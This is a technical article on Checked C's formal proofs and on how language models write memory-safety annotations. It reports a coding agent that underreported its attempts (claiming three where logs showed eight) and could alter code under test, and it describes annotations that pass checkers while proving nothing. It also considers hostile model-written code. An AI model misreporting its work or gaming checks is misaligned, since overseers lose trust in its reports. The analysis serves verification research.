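The premise of the blame theorem is that `e` is well-typed, so the theorem holds regardless of who wrote `e`, how competent they were or what they wanted. It covers a program written by a careful engineer, one that a language model produced by guessing, and one designed to defeat the checker. No well-typed, fully checked CoreChkC program gets stuck, so even a writer with unlimited time and full knowledge of the rules cannot produce one that does.

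Other evidence about code lacks this property. A test suite covers only the inputs that someone chose, so a writer who knows the tests can produce code that passes them and fails elsewhere. A writer's good record on earlier programs is evidence about the next one only if the writer hasn't changed and has no reason to behave differently this time. The theorem has neither problem, so it would apply equally to code from a model that was trying to do harm.

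If the writer marks a whole program as unchecked, the theorem still holds but gives a reviewer no assurance, because any of the code could be to blame. The theorem is therefore useful against an untrusted writer only if someone else decides how much unchecked code to allow. It also applies only to the language in the model, so a hostile writer would look for differences between that language and the one the compiler accepts.

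### What the second model added

The 2019 version of CoreChkC lacked much of what makes Checked C useful. Every array had a fixed size. A program could read `p[1]`, but it could not move `p` and then use it. The language also had no function calls, although Ruef and colleagues showed how to imitate simple ones.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Checked C*, a set of slides from a talk about the 2022 model while it was still in progress, lists what the researchers were adding:

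| Feature | Example | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array of fixed size | `count(5)` | Yes | Yes |
| Array sized at run time | `count(n)` | No | Yes |
| Pointer that moves before use | `q++; *q = 1;` | No | Yes |
| Null-terminated array with bounds widening | `if (*p) { p[0] = 'a'; }` | No | Yes |
| Dependent function type | `f(_Array_ptr<int> a : count(n), int n)` | No | Yes |
| Dynamic cast | `dynamic_bounds_cast` | No | Yes |

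In a dependent function type, the type of one parameter depends on the value of another. The function in the table takes an array `a` and a number `n`, and how long `a` has to be depends on `n`. If it returns an integer, its type is roughly

∀n. (ptrᶜ [(0, n) int], int) → int,

where (0, n) gives the lower and upper bounds of the array. For the call `f(data, 10)`, the checker replaces `n` with 10 and requires `data` to have at least ten elements. This is the formal counterpart of the comparison that the compiler makes at every function call.

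The theorem now covers that comparison, which matters for model-written annotations because the comparison is the only protection against an annotation that overstates the available memory. The slides list dependent types and bounds widening as unsolved technical problems for the Coq version, but the researchers later completed the proof. In the journal version, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) report that any spatial memory error can be blamed on code labelled unchecked.

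The theorem applies only if the comparison succeeds. The `relay` program from the previous section is therefore not well-typed and is not covered by the theorem, even though the compiler accepts it with a warning by default. A team that wants the proof to apply to its code has to treat such warnings as errors.

### What the models leave out

Checked C programs can use several features that neither model includes:

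- **Bounds-safe interfaces.** The body of a function with such an interface may be ordinary C, and then nothing checks that it stays within the declared bounds.
- **C unions.** A union stores values of different types in the same memory, and in the CheckedCBox paper Li and colleagues explain that they omitted unions because Checked C has no safe way to type them.
- **Richer bounds.** In the 2022 model, a bound is a number or a variable plus a number. `count(n + 5)` qualifies, but `count(in_len * 2)` does not.
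- **Variables that change.** In CoreChkC a variable keeps its first value, and the same is true in the CheckedCBox model, which builds on the 2022 one. Only the heap can change, and programs have to express loops as functions that call themselves.
- **The real compiler.** The theorems are about rules on paper, and the compiler is a separate piece of software that is supposed to follow them.

The limit on bounds is awkward for using language models, because researchers wanted a model's help with annotations like `count(in_len * 2)`, the vsftpd example. The published theorem doesn't cover programs with such bounds, though there is no obvious reason why multiplication should break the proof.

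Variables are constant in the models, so a program cannot invalidate the bounds `count(len)` by increasing `len`. The theorems therefore provide no evidence that the compiler handles such assignments correctly.

### The step from the model to compiled code

The models also differ from real Checked C in where they keep the bounds. In the models, every pointer carries its bounds, so a test needs only the pointer, whereas the real compiler builds each test from the program's variables. The proof therefore describes a machine with more information than the real one, and this difference affects the tests that safety depends on.

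Li and colleagues dealt with this by defining a second, simpler language, similar to C without types, in which pointers are plain numbers. They wrote a procedure that translates programs from the model into this language and inserts explicit tests. They wanted to prove a property called simulation, which means that the translated program matches the original step for step and ends with the same result. If this holds, the pointers don't need to carry their bounds, and the model's safety extends to the translation.

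*Formalizing and Evaluating Checked C* tests this property on 20,000 random expressions but does not prove it. The tests used PLT Redex, a tool for writing executable definitions of programming languages. One of the slides lists the result under "Proved Theorems", but another describes it as "stated and validated in PLT Redex". The journal abstract also describes random testing.

Twenty thousand successful tests are good evidence against a common mistake in the translation. If one random expression in a thousand exposed a flaw, the tests would almost certainly have found it. If only one in a million did, they would have had about a 98% chance of missing it. That risk might be acceptable for code from a careful programmer, who is unlikely to stumble on such a rare case. The tests are less reassuring when the writer searches for such cases, because a flaw that is rare among random programs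 may still be easy to find on purpose.

The translation in the model also differs from the one in the Checked C compiler. Li and colleagues compared their model with that compiler separately, using random tests, and found bugs. No theorem covers the LLVM optimizations that remove apparently unnecessary checks.

### Later proofs

CheckedCBox, from 2023, closes part of the gap that the blame theorem leaves in mixed programs. It puts unchecked code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own memory, and adds tainted pointers, which point into that memory. Before checked code uses a tainted pointer, the program tests that the pointer leads into the sandbox. Checked pointers may not cross into unchecked code. A tainted array of checked pointers is therefore illegal, because it would reveal their addresses to that code, but a checked array of tainted pointers is allowed.

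Li and colleagues prove in Coq that a step in unchecked code leaves the checked part of the heap unchanged. They also prove non-exposure, meaning that unchecked code cannot observe a checked pointer's address. Their main theorem, non-crashing, is that a well-typed program never gets stuck. This is stronger than a blame theorem because it rules out the failure instead of identifying what is responsible for it.

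Some of that strength comes from the assumptions. The model starts with two separate heaps, and when unchecked code crashes, a rule makes the crash produce the value 0 and lets the program continue. Both are reasonable descriptions of what a sandbox should do, but the theorem doesn't prove that any particular sandbox does it. The paper's implementation uses WebAssembly, a format for running code in isolation, so WebAssembly is part of the trusted base. The paper also adds function pointers, but it keeps the limit on bounds and again uses random testing for the simulation property.

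*TypeFlexer* (Bhattar, Li and colleagues) proves a similar separation theorem for a system that offers several kinds of isolation. Its model has only integers and simple pointers, without array bounds, and the proof assumes that the trusted part of the program is free of memory errors. Such isolation could protect checked code from the code around it, but the evidence that checked code is safe by itself still has to come from the earlier models.

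None of these theorems establishes temporal safety. CoreChkC has no operation for freeing memory, because Ruef and colleagues were concerned only with spatial safety. *Fat Pointers for Temporal Memory Safety of C* extends Checked C with pointers that detect use after free, but leaves combining them with the spatial checks to future work.

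## How well do language models write annotations, and what happens to the wrong ones?

The blame theorem holds for any writer, but a poor writer leaves more for people to fix and produces programs that stop when they shouldn't. Before language models could write annotations, programmers had help from 3C, a tool that converts C to Checked C by fixed rules. *C to Checked C by 3C* (Machiry, Kastner and colleagues, 2022) argues that 3C's mistakes are not security problems, because 3C is outside the trusted base and the compiler checks the converted program. Microsoft researchers later made the same argument for a language model.

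### What 3C infers and what it misses

3C has two parts. The first, typ3c, determines which pointers can become checked pointers and which type each should have. The second, boun3c, looks for their bounds.

typ3c starts from operations that the compiler could never check, such as turning a number into a pointer, and follows the assignments from there:

```c
void func(int **y, int *z) {
    z = (int *)5;
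    *y = z;
}
```

Here `z` holds an arbitrary address, so it must remain an ordinary pointer. So must `*y`, which receives the value of `z`. But `y` itself is only used to reach another pointer, so it can become a `_Ptr`.

In a large program, one unsafe operation could spread like this through hundreds of functions. typ3c limits the spread at function boundaries. If a function uses its parameter safely, the parameter becomes a checked pointer even when some caller passes an ordinary one. 3C then adds an assumed cast to that call, which is a claim about bounds that nothing tests. The cast marks where the programmer still has work to do. Well before anyone gave this job to a language model, then, an automatic converter was already writing claims that the compiler accepts without proof.

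boun3c begins where the program allocates memory:

```c
int *r = malloc(sizeof(int) * z);
foo(r, z);
```

The first line gives `r` the bounds `count(z)`. The call then passes `r` and `z` to `foo` as, say, `p` and `n`, so `p` probably has the bounds `count(n)`. If the other calls to `foo` are consistent with those bounds, boun3c writes that annotation.

Machiry and colleagues ran 3C on 11 programs totaling about 320,000 lines. typ3c converted 67.9% of the 26,413 pointers, compared with 48.4% for the method that earlier tools used. boun3c found bounds for 77.3% of the array pointers that needed them and 58.9% of the string pointers. Its lowest rate for array pointers was 54.1%, in Lua, which computes most of its array sizes with expressions such as `n*m` that boun3c can't use as bounds. boun3c also gives no bounds to a pointer that the program moves, although the researchers had a prototype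 that did.

3C doesn't restructure code, which greatly affects how closely its output matches a manual port. The researchers took thirteen small programs that people had already ported by hand, removed the annotations but kept the restructured code, and ran 3C on them. The output matched the manual port exactly for five programs. When they ran 3C on the original code instead, the output didn't match for any of them.

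### How MSA divides the work

MSA, Mohammed and colleagues' tool, runs 3C first and uses a language model for the remaining pointers. It switches off 3C's heuristics, which are guesses such as treating a number that follows an array in a parameter list as the array's length. Mohammed and colleagues thought nearly a third of the guesses 3C made on their programs were wrong, although Machiry and colleagues had checked a sample of such guesses and found them valid.

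The rest of the process goes as follows:

1. MSA builds a dependency graph of the program. Each function, type, global variable and macro is a node, with an arrow to everything it uses directly.
2. It works through the graph from the bottom up, so that it handles a function only after the functions it calls. Where functions call each other in a circle, it breaks the circle at an arbitrary point.
3. For each function, it sends the model an explanation of Checked C, one or two worked examples, the function's code, the declarations of whatever the code uses, and a record of the changes made to those so far. The model returns a patch, which is a list of lines to replace.
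4. MSA asks for ten answers to each prompt and takes a majority vote among the patches.

The order matters because one function's annotations can depend on another's. When the model reaches a function that passes its buffer to `memcpy` or a helper, it already has annotations showing how much memory that call requires.

The vote should remove mistakes that the model makes only occasionally, but it can't help when the model misreads a piece of code the same way every time.

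For each pointer that needs bounds, the prompt offers the model four choices:

- Write a `count` or `bounds` annotation, if it is completely sure that the bounds are valid.
- Answer "unknown", leave the line as it is and explain what information is missing.
- Change an array pointer to a string pointer, if the code shows that the array ends with a terminator.
- Add a parameter for the length, and use it in the annotation.

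The "unknown" option is meant to reduce invented annotations. Missing and wrong annotations both take a programmer time to fix, but the programmer has to find the wrong ones first.

When the model adds a length parameter to a function, the callers must supply the length, and MSA has not reached them yet. For example, Lua's function `luaL_setfuncs` goes through an array of records until it finds one with no name. Checked C has no annotation for an array that ends that way, so the model added a length parameter called `l_count`. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying difficulty as common in systems code, because the conditions that make a function safe are usually implicit in its callers.

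MSA makes two more passes. One replaces arrays of arrays, which Checked C can't annotate, with arrays of structures that each hold a pointer and its length. The other handles global variables and structure members. Several functions may use the same global variable, and because the model processes one function at a time, it can give the variable conflicting bounds. MSA discards those annotations, creates a new variable to hold the length, and prompts the model to update it wherever the program assigns the pointer.

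Dividing a program into parts made a large difference even when the whole program fit into one prompt. On four benchmark programs of 445 to 702 lines, MSA, which divides the program up, got 86% of the annotations right. When the model was given the same instructions and the whole program at once, it got 35% right. Without the explanation of Checked C, most of its answers were that the problem was too hard or that there were no pointers to annotate.

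### What GPT-4 got right

The model was GPT-4, so the results reflect what was possible in early 2024. Mohammed and colleagues chose five real programs on which 3C had done poorly: Lua, vsftpd, the media server icecast, the web server thttpd, and libarchive, a library for archive files. After 3C ran, 922 pointers still needed annotations. (For libarchive, the researchers assessed only a sample.) MSA annotated 877 of them, 797 correctly and 80 incorrectly. It left the other 45 without annotations, mostly because the model answered "unknown".

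| | Needed | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array pointers | 272 | 212 | 78% |
| String pointers | 650 | 585 | 90% |
| Total | 922 | 797 | 86% |

The total overstates how well the model reasoned about lengths. Of the 585 correct string annotations, 532 were `count(0)`, which declares only that the string has a terminator. The `has_two_chars` function had the same bounds earlier without any annotation. The model still had to recognise that the pointer was a string and that the code needed no wider bounds. In thttpd's `defang` function, 3C had mistaken a string for an ordinary array, and the model corrected it. Excluding those 532, the model correctly annotated 265 of the remaining 390 pointers, or 68%.

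Some of the 265 are impressive. In icecast, one function turns a 16-byte digest into text by calling a helper whose result has bounds `count(n * 2)`. When annotating this function, the model inferred that the text had 32 characters.

"Correct" mostly means that the researchers judged the annotation correct. Several of them assessed the annotations separately, then discussed them until they agreed. For the small benchmarks and vsftpd, they also had versions that compiled, which confirmed their judgements. They had no such test for the other four programs.

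GPT-4 may also have seen some of the answers in training, because Checked C versions of icecast, thttpd and vsftpd were public. The researchers knew of no such versions of Lua or libarchive and got broadly similar results on them, so memorization probably doesn't explain much of the success.

*LLM Assistance for Memory Safety* (Mohammed, Lal and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, appeared a year later and reports the same figure of 86%. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of MSA with a later model.

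### Porting vsftpd

An annotated program may still not compile. Mohammed and colleagues completed a port of one program, vsftpd, which has about 14,700 lines.

The researchers first removed the wrong annotations from MSA's output and added the missing ones. Of the 134 annotations that vsftpd needed, 123 were right, and these accounted for 250 edits. (The 123 must include the 22 that 3C had found, since 134 is the total before either tool ran.) The other 11 took 28 edits by hand. The researchers then had to change another 148 lines before the Checked C compiler accepted the program. By their count, MSA had done roughly 58% of the work, or 250 of 426 edits. They considered the last 148 edits the easiest.

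Some of those edits were harmless to the guarantee. Where the code used one pointer for arrays of different sizes, the researchers gave each array its own variable. Where the compiler couldn't work out the bounds, they sometimes added a dynamic cast. In other places they added assumed casts, and they give this example:

```c
// p is a string pointer with bounds count(0)
if (p[0] != '-') {
    ...
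} else {
    // the code uses p[1]
}
```

In the `else` branch, `p[0]` is a hyphen, not a terminator, so the string continues and `p[1]` exists. The compiler could not infer that, but the assumed cast made it accept the access. A dynamic cast would have stopped the program every time, because `count(1)` is wider than `count(0)`.

The cast is correct and the access is safe. But suppose a later writer changes the condition to `p[0] != '\0'`. The `else` branch now runs only for an empty string, where `p[1]` is beyond the terminator. Because of the cast, the compiler still treats that memory as in bounds, and the program reads it without a check. Under the widening rule, a second condition inside the branch, `if (p[0] != '\0')`, should have let the code compile without a cast. It would have added one redundant comparison and kept the access safe after the change.

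In a talk about the 2025 version, Aseem Rastogi, one of the researchers, made the broad claim that the compiler "guarantees memory safety even when the annotations are incorrect." In vsftpd, that is true only if every assumed cast is right. People, not the model, wrote those casts and presumably thought about each one, so the safety of the finished server depends partly on their judgement. The paper doesn't give the number of casts a reader would need to review.

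The problem would be worse if a model had also done the last stage. An assumed cast removes the error for any bounds the compiler rejects, and a model told to keep editing until the program compiles could easily add one.

Machiry and colleagues had ported the same server two years earlier, using 3C and no language model, and they also needed trusted casts. They needed some of them because their compiler did not yet widen a string's bounds after a call to `strlen`. When they finished, 97 pointers remained unchecked, in blocks that they inspected until they were convinced the code was safe.

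Once the new port compiled, Mohammed and colleagues started the server and expected to debug failed run-time tests, but none failed. They describe no systematic testing, so this shows only that the annotations were good enough for ordinary use.

### A wrong annotation in Lua

Most of the 80 wrong annotations were on pointers that the code used in an unusual way. Lua keeps the values it is working with on a stack, and the function `copy2buff` copies the last `n` of them into a buffer. Its parameter `top` is the address just after the last value, so the function reads backwards from there. This is a simplified version with the annotation that the model wrote:

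```c
void copy2buff(_Array_ptr<StackValue> top : count(n), int n) {
    do {
        // use *(top - n)
    } while (--n > 0);
}
```

`count(n)` covers the `n` elements from `top` upwards. The function needs the `n` elements below it, which would be `bounds(top - n, top)`. Suppose `top` is address 1000, each element takes 16 bytes, and `n` is 3:

| | `count(n)` | `bounds(top - n, top)` |
|---|---|---|
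| Permitted addresses | 1000 to 1047 | 952 to 999 |
| First access, `top - 3` | 952 | 952 |
| Test before the access | 1000 ≤ 952 < 1048 | 952 ≤ 952 < 1000 |
| Result | The program stops | The program continues |

With the right annotation, the loop then reads at 968 and 984, and the permitted range shrinks along with `n`, whereas the program never reads anything if it has the wrong annotation.

The compiler might have reported a problem even earlier, because each caller now has to supply three elements above `top`. It would report an error if it could show that the stack had no room for them. If it could only give a warning, ignoring it would be harmless here, because the function never touches the memory above `top`.

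Any call to `copy2buff` fails at once, so a single test that calls the function would expose the mistake. But an annotation that is wrong only for rare inputs could get through testing and later stop a live server. Stopping the server is still better than a buffer overflow, but an attacker who finds the right input can use it to take the server down.

### Where wrong annotations end up

Whether an annotation is wrong, and how, depends on three stretches of memory. Let U be the memory that the function tries to use, D the memory that the annotation declares, and M the memory that the caller really supplies. A program that is both safe and working has

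U ⊆ D ⊆ M.

The compile-time comparison is meant to establish that D ⊆ M, and the run-time tests stop any access outside D. If the comparison is correct, every access that passes the tests is inside D and therefore inside M, whatever the writer intended.

If the annotation declares more than a caller supplies, D ⊆ M is false and the compiler can reject the call. Machiry and colleagues ran into this when they ported tiny-bignum, a small library for arithmetic on very large numbers. 3C inferred the size of a text buffer, and the compiler rejected calls that passed buffers one byte too short because someone had forgotten the terminator. The annotation was right and the program was wrong, but the compiler would have given the same error if the program had been right and the annotation wrong, because it can only detect that the two don't match.

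**The program stops at run time** if the function uses memory outside the declared range, making U ⊆ D false, as in `copy2buff`. A failed run-time test revealed the same kind of bug in tiny-bignum, where a loop that converted a number to text made sure there was room for two more characters and then called a function that could write eight.

The checker can accept an annotation that declares less memory than exists but still covers everything the function does. vsftpd, for example, keeps strings in a structure that records both the length of the text and the capacity of the buffer, and 3C could not work out which of the two was the bound. If a writer chooses the length, reading the text works normally. The mistake shows only when code tries to add text in the spare space. The program then stops, and someone has to change the annotation.

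An annotation that declares more memory than the function needs is also harmless, as long as every caller has the extra memory. If a function uses `n` elements and its annotation requires `2 * n`, callers with buffers that large are unaffected, and the compiler rejects the others.

A wrong annotation can cause an out-of-bounds access only if D is larger than M and nothing catches the error. The error goes uncaught when someone ignores a warning, as in the `relay` program, or when an assumed cast replaces the comparison.

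Mohammed and colleagues do not report how their 80 wrong annotations would have divided among these outcomes. They compiled only one program, vsftpd, and removed its wrong annotations first. The design of the language gives good reason to believe their claim that the compiler deals with the model's mistakes, but they didn't measure this.

### Later models and other checkers

Researchers have since tried newer models on other annotation languages for C. *CNnotator* (Byrnes and Dodds, 2026) uses CN, in which an annotation states what memory a function takes over from its caller and what it gives back. CN annotations cover freed memory as well as bounds, so the writer has to specify more than in Checked C. The tool has a model write an annotation for one function, then tests the function on 100 automatically generated inputs. If a test fails, the tool gives the model the error and lets it try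 again, up to six times.

They used 31 functions, 14 from CN's own benchmarks and 17 harder ones that language models had written to be difficult. All five models came from OpenAI:

| Model | Right on the first attempt | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 90.3% | 96.8% |
| o4-mini | 74.2% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 71.0% |
| o3-mini | 61.3% | 64.5% |

For o3, that is 28 functions on the first attempt and 30 in the end. The count is a little generous, since an answer with faulty syntax didn't use up the attempt and the model could start over twice. Most of the examples were under 50 lines long with simple control flow, so the figures can't be compared with MSA's 86% on whole programs to measure progress. They do suggest that o3, an April 2025 model well behind the current ones, rarely had trouble with memory use in short functions.

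Byrnes and Dodds write that with a trustworthy checker "we don't need to trust the guesser," but their own checker was weaker than that claim requires. CN can prove an annotation correct, but the researchers used tests instead. *Escaping Isla Nublar*, an earlier account of the project from Galois, the company where Byrnes built the tool, explains that proofs would have required further annotations inside each function, such as loop invariants (facts that stay true on every pass through a loop). Because a wrong annotation can pass 100 tests, the researchers also inspected by hand all of o3's annotations and the other models' annotations on the harder functions. They found none that was wrong.

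The tests also can't detect an annotation that requires too much memory, because the testing tool uses the annotation to decide how much memory to create for each test. If the annotation requires twice as much memory as the function needs, every test supplies twice as much and the function passes. In the notation above, the tests set M equal to D, whereas Checked C compares D with what real callers supply. CNnotator instead relies on showing the model the whole program, and the researchers checked by hand that no annotation conflicted with the way the program used the function.

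How well a model writes annotations depends a lot on the setup, as work on ACSL shows. ACSL is an annotation language that can also describe what a function should compute, and its checker, Frama-C, tries to prove that the code satisfies the annotations. *AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) gave the model an analysis of each program's arithmetic, loops and return values, and returned failed proofs to it for another try. With Gemini 3, the tool produced annotations for 98% of 604 programs, and Frama-C fully proved 96%. Compared with prompts that contained only the code, adding the analysis raised the share of full proofs by 24.7% to 51.7%, depending on the model. MSA also benefited from combining a model with conventional program analysis.

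Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, gave models one attempt and no feedback. On 355 programs, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OLMo 3.1 all had lower average proof rates than a simple script that inserts annotations from fixed patterns. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the script only wrote safety conditions, while the models could also try to describe what the program computes. Feedback doesn't always fix the annotations either. In *CASP* (2025), the source of those programs, a model repaired 177 of 888 annotated files that had failed verification.

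A high proof rate can also make the annotations look better than they are. Beg and colleagues found that some of the models' annotations were trivially true, so they passed but proved nothing useful. An annotation can also make the proof easy by allowing too few inputs. One example in *AutoACSL* is a function that averages an array, which can fail if the array is empty or the sum gets too large. If an annotation allowed only one-element arrays containing zero, neither failure could happen, and Frama-C could prove the function safe for those inputs. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) calls such a proof "inherently specification-relative." A bounds annotation leaves less room for this problem because it can only describe a range of memory and every caller has to meet it.

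When a checker only looks for likely bugs, people have to deal with the doubtful annotations. *LAMeD* (2025) used model-written annotations to help two analysis tools find memory leaks, which occur when a program fails to free memory it no longer needs. Both tools found more real leaks, but they also produced far more warnings on some projects.

Byrnes and Dodds also built a second version of CNnotator in which Claude Code, an agent that edits files itself, handled the entire process. They built it in less than a day, compared with several weeks for the original, and it performed about as well in limited tests. But the original inserts annotations with a fixed script and so can't change any other code, whereas the agent could change the function under test instead of reporting that it had found no annotation. The agent's reports were also unreliable. In one case it reported three attempts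 when the logs showed eight, and later explained that it had left out the ones it classed as unimportant.

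## Where does the guarantee end in a partly annotated program?

In fully checked code, a wrong annotation produces a compiler message or stops the program. Few converted programs are fully checked, though, and a mixed program can still have buffer overflows. According to the blame theorem, unchecked code must have caused them, but they can happen inside a checked function.

### How unchecked code corrupts checked code

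Checked and unchecked functions in the same program share one memory. Here the unchecked function `set_tag` can overwrite a number that the checked function `get` relies on:

```c
struct message {
    char tag[4];
    unsigned int len;
    _Array_ptr<char> text : count(len);
};

void set_tag(struct message *m, char *s) {
    for (int i = 0; s[i] != '\0'; i++)
        m->tag[i] = s[i];
}

_Checked char get(_Ptr<struct message> m, unsigned int i) {
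    return m->text[i];
}
```

Suppose `text` has ten elements and `len` is 10. On an ordinary PC, `tag` takes up the first four bytes of the structure and `len` the next four. If `set_tag` copies the letters ABCDEFGH, the last four land on `len`, where they amount to the number 1,212,630,597. Checked code then calls `get(m, 1000)`, and the program tests whether

text ≤ text + 1000 < text + 1,212,630,597.

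The test succeeds and `get` reads memory far beyond the array. The compiler inserted the correct test in the right place, but the test depends on `len`, which an ordinary pointer can overwrite.

An overflow can also overwrite the checked pointer itself. In an example from the 2018 Checked C paper, a function reads input into an ordinary buffer until it receives a zero, then stores its result through a checked pointer called `out`. A long enough input can run past the buffer and replace the address in `out`. The program checks a `_Ptr` only for null, so it would then write to almost any address the attacker chose.

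The blame theorem correctly attributes both failures to the loops that overran their buffers. This helps a reviewer decide which code to read, but it doesn't stop a server from leaking a password. Machiry and colleagues argue that the risk of an exploitable vulnerability falls as more of the program runs in checked regions. That seems right, because an overflow can start in fewer places, but a single overflow may still be enough for an attacker.

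### Three statements that the compiler takes on trust

The previous section used U for the memory a function tries to use, D for the memory its annotation declares and M for the memory the caller supplies. Safety requires U ⊆ D ⊆ M. The run-time tests enforce the first part and the compile-time comparison the second. A writer can get around one or both in three ways:

| | What the compiler verifies | What it assumes | Can checked code use it? |
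|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked block | Uses of checked pointers | Ordinary pointers stay within their memory | Yes, a checked function can contain one |
| Assumed cast | Later uses of the pointer, against the new bounds | The new bounds are real (D ⊆ M) | Only inside an unchecked block |
| Bounds-safe interface on an ordinary function | Each checked caller supplies enough memory | The function stays within that memory (U ⊆ D) | Yes, by calling the function |

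**Unchecked blocks.** In a checked region, a program can't read or write through ordinary pointers, cast anything to a checked pointer type, or call functions like `printf` that take a variable number of arguments. An `_Unchecked` block lifts these restrictions. Even a block that only calls `printf` can be unsafe, because `printf("%s", s)` reads memory until it finds a null terminator, and nothing checks that `s` has one.

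The code around an unchecked block can matter as much as the block. This is a simplified version of an example from Ruef and colleagues, in which a function hands out parts of a large ordinary array:

```c
static char region[1000];
static unsigned int used = 0;

_Checked void reserve(_Ptr<struct buf> q, unsigned int len) {
    if (used < 1000 && len <= 1000 - used) {
        _Unchecked {
            q->dat = &region[used];
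            q->sz = len;
        }
        used += len;
    }
}
```

Here `dat` is a checked pointer with bounds `count(sz)`. The two lines in the unchecked block are safe only because the condition above them guarantees that `len` elements are left. Suppose a writer changes the second half of the condition to `len <= 1000`. If the program has already used 900 elements and `len` is 1,000, `dat` gets bounds that extend 900 elements past the end of `region`.

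The writer has changed only checked code. The theorem still holds, because an unchecked step created the bad pointer. But a reviewer who follows Ruef and colleagues' advice to concentrate on unchecked regions also has to read any checked code that those regions depend on.

**Assumed casts.** Suppose `p` is an ordinary pointer to ten integers, and a writer puts this in an unchecked block:

```c
_Assume_bounds_cast<_Array_ptr<int>>(p, count(100))
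```

The compiler treats the result as a checked pointer with room for 100 elements. The program can pass it to a checked function that requires 100 elements, and every bounds check in that function will succeed. The out-of-bounds reads then happen in correct code that may be far from the cast.

A dynamic cast would be safer than an assumed one, but it compares the new bounds with the old ones, and an ordinary pointer usually has none. When converting an ordinary pointer, a writer may therefore have no alternative that is checked at run time. In vsftpd, however, Mohammed and colleagues used assumed casts because the compiler could not verify a correct argument about a string.

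**Bounds-safe interfaces.** An interface lets checked code call a function that nobody has converted. This is the one for `memcpy`, from the Checked C wiki, without the parts that don't matter here:

```c
void *memcpy(void *dest : byte_count(n),
             const void *src : byte_count(n), size_t n);
```

If checked code calls `memcpy` to copy three integers from an array of two, the compiler rejects the call. It does not check that `memcpy` itself touches only the number of bytes requested, because the function's body is ordinary C and the program may only have a compiled copy of it. If a function's body is in a checked region, the compiler checks it as though the parameters had checked types, so it no longer has to assume that the body respects the interface.

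The compiler also has to trust ordinary callers. This function is legal in unchecked code:

```c
void f(char *buf : count(n), int n) {
    _Array_ptr<char> c : count(n) = buf;
}
```

`buf` is an ordinary pointer, but the compiler lets the function assign it to a checked one because the interface declares its bounds. According to the wiki, those bounds are "trusted and assumed to be true." An unchecked caller could pass a buffer that is too short. According to Machiry and colleagues, an interface on a checked function in effect adds an invisible assumed cast to each call from unchecked code.

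Even an interface with the right bounds can let a program corrupt checked pointers. `memcpy` copies bytes regardless of what they represent, so a program could copy numbers over an array of checked pointers. Every byte would stay within bounds, but the pointers would then contain arbitrary addresses. According to the wiki, calls to `memcpy` may not preserve type safety, and a better interface is possible.

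Interfaces are the easiest of the three to overlook, because checked code can call an ordinary function without an unchecked block. The "hello, world" program in the Checked C manual has all its code in a checked region and never uses the word `unchecked`, yet it calls `puts` from the standard library. Its safety depends on the library and on the header file, supplied with the compiler, that declares the interface for `puts`.

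Machiry and colleagues give a similar example to show how a conversion progresses. 3C's first version contains two assumed casts, both because the program passes a pointer to an external function, `recordptr`, which has no interface. In the finished version, the programmer has added an interface for `recordptr`, the casts are gone, and all the remaining functions are in checked regions. The programmer has replaced two assumptions about pointers with one about `recordptr`, although the code looks fully checked.

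Machiry and colleagues point out that every safe language has this problem when it calls code in another language. Checked C programs are likely to have more such calls than most, because the language exists for converting C a piece at a time. Ruef and colleagues ran an early conversion tool on five programs. The tool added an interface where a function handled a pointer safely but some caller might not, so each interface marks a place where ordinary code could pass in a bad pointer. It added interfaces to 9,132 of the 23,305 function declarations and definitions in the database SQLite, and to 784 of the 2,708 in Lua.

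### A worked example: sixteen bytes in a buffer for eight

Suppose a library contains this function, written in ordinary C:

```c
void make_id(char *out) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
        out[i] = 'A' + i;
}
```

It writes the sixteen letters from A to P. Someone who wants to call it from checked code misjudges the length and declares this interface:

```c
void make_id(char *out : count(8));
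```

The rest of the program is in a checked region:

```c
struct account {
    char id _Checked[8];
    long long balance;
};

_Checked int main(void) {
    struct account a = { .balance = 100 };
    make_id(a.id);
    return a.balance == 100;
}
```

At the call, the compiler compares the required bounds, `bounds(a.id, a.id + 8)`, with those of the eight-element array `a.id`. They are identical, so the compiler accepts the call without a warning. It then converts the checked pointer to an ordinary one, which the rules allow because `make_id` has an interface.

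Inside `make_id`, `out` is an ordinary pointer, so the program doesn't check writes through it. The letters A to H fill `id`. On an ordinary PC, the other eight letters overwrite `balance`, changing it from 100 to about 5.8 quintillion. When `make_id` returns, checked code reads the wrong balance. No check fails then either, because `balance` is a valid variable.

If `make_id` had been checked code with the same annotation, the program would have stopped before the ninth write. With the right interface, `count(16)`, the compiler would have rejected the call because the array is too short.

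If an annotation in checked code declares too little memory, the program stops. The same mistake in the interface of an ordinary function lets the function overwrite other data. For an ordinary function, it is therefore safer to declare too much memory, which only makes the compiler reject some harmless calls.

### When the writer joins the trusted base

When an annotation such as `count(8)` is on checked code, the compiler compares it with what callers supply, and the running program tests it at each access. When the same annotation is on ordinary code, the compiler assumes that the function obeys it. If a language model writes such an interface and gets it wrong, checked code can be corrupted without any message. The model is then part of the trusted base, even if the compiler checks everything else strictly.

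This also limits the argument that a conversion tool's mistakes can't compromise safety. When a function uses a pointer unsafely, 3C gives it an interface so that its callers can still be checked. In the `recordptr` example, 3C put the bounds `count(n)` on a function whose body it had left as ordinary C. It inferred these bounds correctly, but if they had been too small for what the function did, the compiler couldn't have detected the error. MSA has a language model fill in bounds that 3C can't find, so the model's annotations could be on such functions too.

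A wrong interface is also harder to detect by testing than a wrong annotation in checked code. A call to `copy2buff`, the Lua function from the previous section, stopped the program immediately, but `make_id` returns normally, so a test would catch the mistake only if it checked the balance afterwards.

### Isolating the unchecked code with CheckedCBox

CheckedCBox, from Li and colleagues, moves unchecked functions into a sandbox so that they can't reach, and so can't corrupt, the memory of checked code. The main program accesses the sandbox's memory through tainted pointers.

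The paper's example is a small network server. One of its functions, `process_req1`, reads a number from an incoming message and uses it as an array index without checking it, so whoever sends the message can choose where the server writes. A developer would isolate the function as follows:

1. The developer marks `process_req1` as `_Tainted`.
2. The type checker reports other declarations that have to change as a result. For example, the message buffer must now be in the sandbox, so the developer replaces the ordinary array with a call to `sbx_allocate`.
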